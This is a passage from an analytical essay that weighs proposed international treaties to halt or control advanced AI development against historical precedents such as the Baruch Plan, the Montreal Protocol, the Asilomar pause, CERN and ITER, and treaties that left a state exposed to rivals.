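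A ban on superintelligence meets only some of these conditions. "No superintelligence" is as simple as "no gas", but many governments already expect advanced AI to be extremely useful. Judging a training run by its purpose would also work poorly, because developers cannot tell in advance what the run will produce. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to combine purpose with numerical limits by presuming that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The ban would then depend on limits that governments had to keep changing.

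Early bans have also failed once a weapon became useful. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, after the first aeroplanes had flown, but France, Germany and Russia did not join. Both sides bombed from the air in the First World War.

Scher would answer that superintelligence is different because it would destroy the country that built it. If so, a government would lose as little by giving it up as the superpowers lost by keeping bombs out of orbit. But leaders today would have to accept a disputed prediction, whereas generals in 1967 could see that missiles were better than orbital bombs.

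### The Baruch Plan and giving up a lead

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb when no other country had one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a rare moment because influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly.

The offer grew out of a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, produced that March. Many of its ideas came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that made material for bombs. The Authority would also do research, including on weapons. Countries could run less dangerous facilities under licence.

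Oppenheimer and the other advisers did not think inspection would be enough, because inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for if countries could legally own dangerous ones. Under exclusive ownership by the Authority, any dangerous plant it did not own would be a violation. The advisers also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the advisers relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

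President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

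Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty. Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations at home. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and objected that the Authority, which would probably have a pro-American majority, could control part of the Soviet economy. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted some inspection of declared plants, but it never accepted international ownership.

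The two governments also wanted to take the steps in opposite orders.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | Survey the world's uranium and set up controls | Ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones |
| Later | Stop making bombs, dispose of existing ones and share the knowledge | Work out the controls |
| Who is exposed | The Soviet Union reveals its mines and factories while the United States still has bombs | The United States disarms before anyone can check on the Soviet Union |

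On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the talks to May 1948, when the commission admitted in its third report that they had reached a stalemate. Governments suspended the talks in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet nuclear test.

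Accounts of the failure differ on how much the American terms mattered. Wu criticises the US government for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. American forces also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity.

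Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union had sped up its own bomb project in August 1945. Asterisk quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have abandoned it, because he understood that Truman would not give up American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected different things and increasingly distrusted each other, and by mid-1946 the American administration had itself lost hope. But historians have studied American decisions much more closely than Soviet ones, so judgements about what Stalin might have accepted are less certain.

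The AI plans avoid the dispute about who goes first. MIRI's draft, for instance, gives both countries the same 120 days to declare their chips. But the United States would still give up its lead, and Zaidi and Dafoe give reason to think that lead could be worth more than its atomic one. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further improvement stops helping. The nuclear danger was also easier to see in 1946, after Hiroshima, than the danger from AI is now. Forethought also worries that Plan A, by publishing algorithms and letting China catch up in chips, would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed.

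A defender could reply that leading states did give up an advantage under the Washington Naval Treaty. Britain, which could not afford to outbuild the Americans, accepted a navy no larger than theirs. The United States scrapped battleships it was still building, which Congress was reluctant to pay for. This suggests that governments will give up a lead they doubt they can keep. American leaders in the 1940s were too confident of their nuclear lead. Early in 1949, according to Asterisk, their intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, about four years later than it did. Washington would find it much easier to give up a lead in AI that it saw as temporary than one it expected an intelligence explosion to make permanent.

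### Ending a profitable product

CFCs were profitable, yet their producers came to support the Montreal Protocol. The largest, the American company DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. Around 1980 it largely stopped looking for substitutes, which would cost several times as much and find few buyers while CFCs were legal. A ban would create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. American producers also expected their own government to restrict CFCs, and they preferred a treaty that restricted their European competitors too. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated regions, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

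The treaty's limits on trade with outsiders also protected companies that complied. Members could refuse even products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a manufacturer gained little by moving to a country outside the treaty. Richer countries paid poorer ones through the Multilateral Fund, which they created in 1990 with $160 million for the first three years. They promised another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

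The AI plans already copy both measures. MIRI's plan would impose chip controls on outsiders, and Plan A would share wealth. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take over private chips if it compensated the owners, under the same power it uses to take land for roads.

The main difficulty is finding a substitute. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold, but buyers of advanced AI want the capability itself, which is also what makes it dangerous. MIRI's draft would let companies sell existing models and specialised ones, but investors have paid for the prospect of much better models. The draft also lets the governing council cap chip production, which would hurt chip companies directly. Industry would find Plan A easier to accept, because it allows chip sales to grow enormously and lets companies sell better models as the ceiling rises.

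Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with NVIDIA's stock market value, then $4 trillion, to show the difference in scale. This exaggerates the gap because it compares an industry's sales with a company's value. NVIDIA's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, still 13 times the CFC figure. Forethought points out that NVIDIA has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips.

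A defender of these plans could cite the slave trade, which governments ended without offering a substitute. Britain outlawed its own slave trade in 1807, paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty to give up its trade, and sent the navy to stop slave ships. Governments can therefore shut down a lucrative business when enough people find it intolerable. But traders were still taking enslaved Africans to Cuba in the 1860s, even though Britain had the strongest navy in the world.

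### Stopping a line of research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses. No government ordered the pause, but scientists appear to have kept to it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then wrote guidelines for the research it funded, and relaxed them as the fears faded.

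The pause on recombinant DNA research lasted seven months, and the scientists who called for it expected the work to resume. It affected a small number of laboratories, most of which depended on public money. Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit the technique, was founded in 1976, after the pause had ended. A ban on AI research would have to stop thousands of people, many of them at rich companies, perhaps for decades. Under the book's draft, governments could not support banned research, even by teaching or publishing it.

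Wu notes that American nuclear physicists began to withhold their results well before the wartime bomb project started. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, which prompted him to write to Stalin urging work on a bomb. Another extract in BlueDot's collection, by Rosenthal and Stern, explains that the compulsory secrecy that followed the war failed to stop the Soviet Union, because Soviet agents had already obtained American information and Soviet scientists were good enough to use it.

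Secrecy also hides research without ending it, and American courts have never fully settled how far secrecy rules can go. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to block an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy law violated freedom of speech.

Human cloning came closer to a worldwide research ban. UN members discussed a treaty for several years. Cloning babies had few defenders, but members could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which might produce useful treatments. In 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration.

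Scher calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" and notes that governments already forbid people to develop biological and chemical weapons. But those bans depend on the purpose of the work, which does little to separate safe AI research from dangerous research. A stronger argument is that frontier AI research often needs a lot of computing power, so limits on chips would restrict some of it, though they would do little to stop the many advances that researchers can make with only a few chips.

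### CERN and ITER as models

*A Narrow Path* proposes a joint AI laboratory, GUARD. Scher and colleagues also suggest that a carefully monitored global project could be one condition for lifting MIRI's restrictions. An obvious model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954 to build accelerators few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so its members had few secrets to argue over. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

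ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a closer match because China, Russia and the United States are all members, and they have kept working together during that war. But the project has been slow. Gorbachev proposed it to President Reagan in 1985, the members signed their agreement in 2006, and under a schedule announced in 2024 they expect research to start in 2034. Each member also makes parts of the reactor at home and learns from doing so. This is a benefit in fusion, but a superintelligence project run this way would spread knowledge that the plans are meant to contain.

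Members of CERN and ITER may build their own accelerators and reactors, but GUARD's members would ban the work done there everywhere else. The closest earlier proposal was the Atomic Development Authority of 1946, which was never created. ControlAI could answer that national laws and chip controls, not GUARD itself, would enforce its monopoly. In that case, ITER is a fair precedent for the laboratory but not for the ban.

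### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A uses nearly all of a country's data centres to guarantee an agreement, and no known treaty has put so much of an economy at risk. European rulers used to guarantee some treaties in a similar way, with hostages. In 1748 Britain sent two noblemen to France, to stay until Britain had handed back Cape Breton Island.

The Rhineland is perhaps the nearest case. After the First World War, the victors barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications there, which left much of its heavy industry exposed to France. In 1923 France took advantage of this and, with Belgium, occupied the industrial Ruhr to collect overdue reparations. Critics of Plan A similarly fear that a government might threaten a rival's data centres over matters unrelated to AI. Germany had accepted the demilitarisation only after losing the war, and it sent its army back into the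 Rhineland in 1936.

Governments do keep money where rivals can freeze it. In 2022 Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia had held the money abroad for convenience, and the risk of losing it did not prevent the invasion.

Agreeing in advance that others may intervene has slightly more precedent. Under a 1960 treaty, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take action, but only to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. The book's draft AI treaty bars anyone from using an attack on a forbidden project as a pretext for taking territory, but the Cyprus treaty also limited the purpose of intervention.

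Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately left most of their people without missile defences for almost 30 years, which Plan A's defenders could cite as a precedent for governments choosing to be vulnerable. But each country guarded its own missiles and could retaliate if attacked, whereas a country that lost its data centres under Plan A would lose much of its economy.

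Forethought suggests barring American forces from the area around American data centres, so that they could not defend a site after the government broke the deal. Governments could first test the idea at one data centre each, to see whether military leaders would accept it there before being asked to accept it for nearly all of their country's AI chips.
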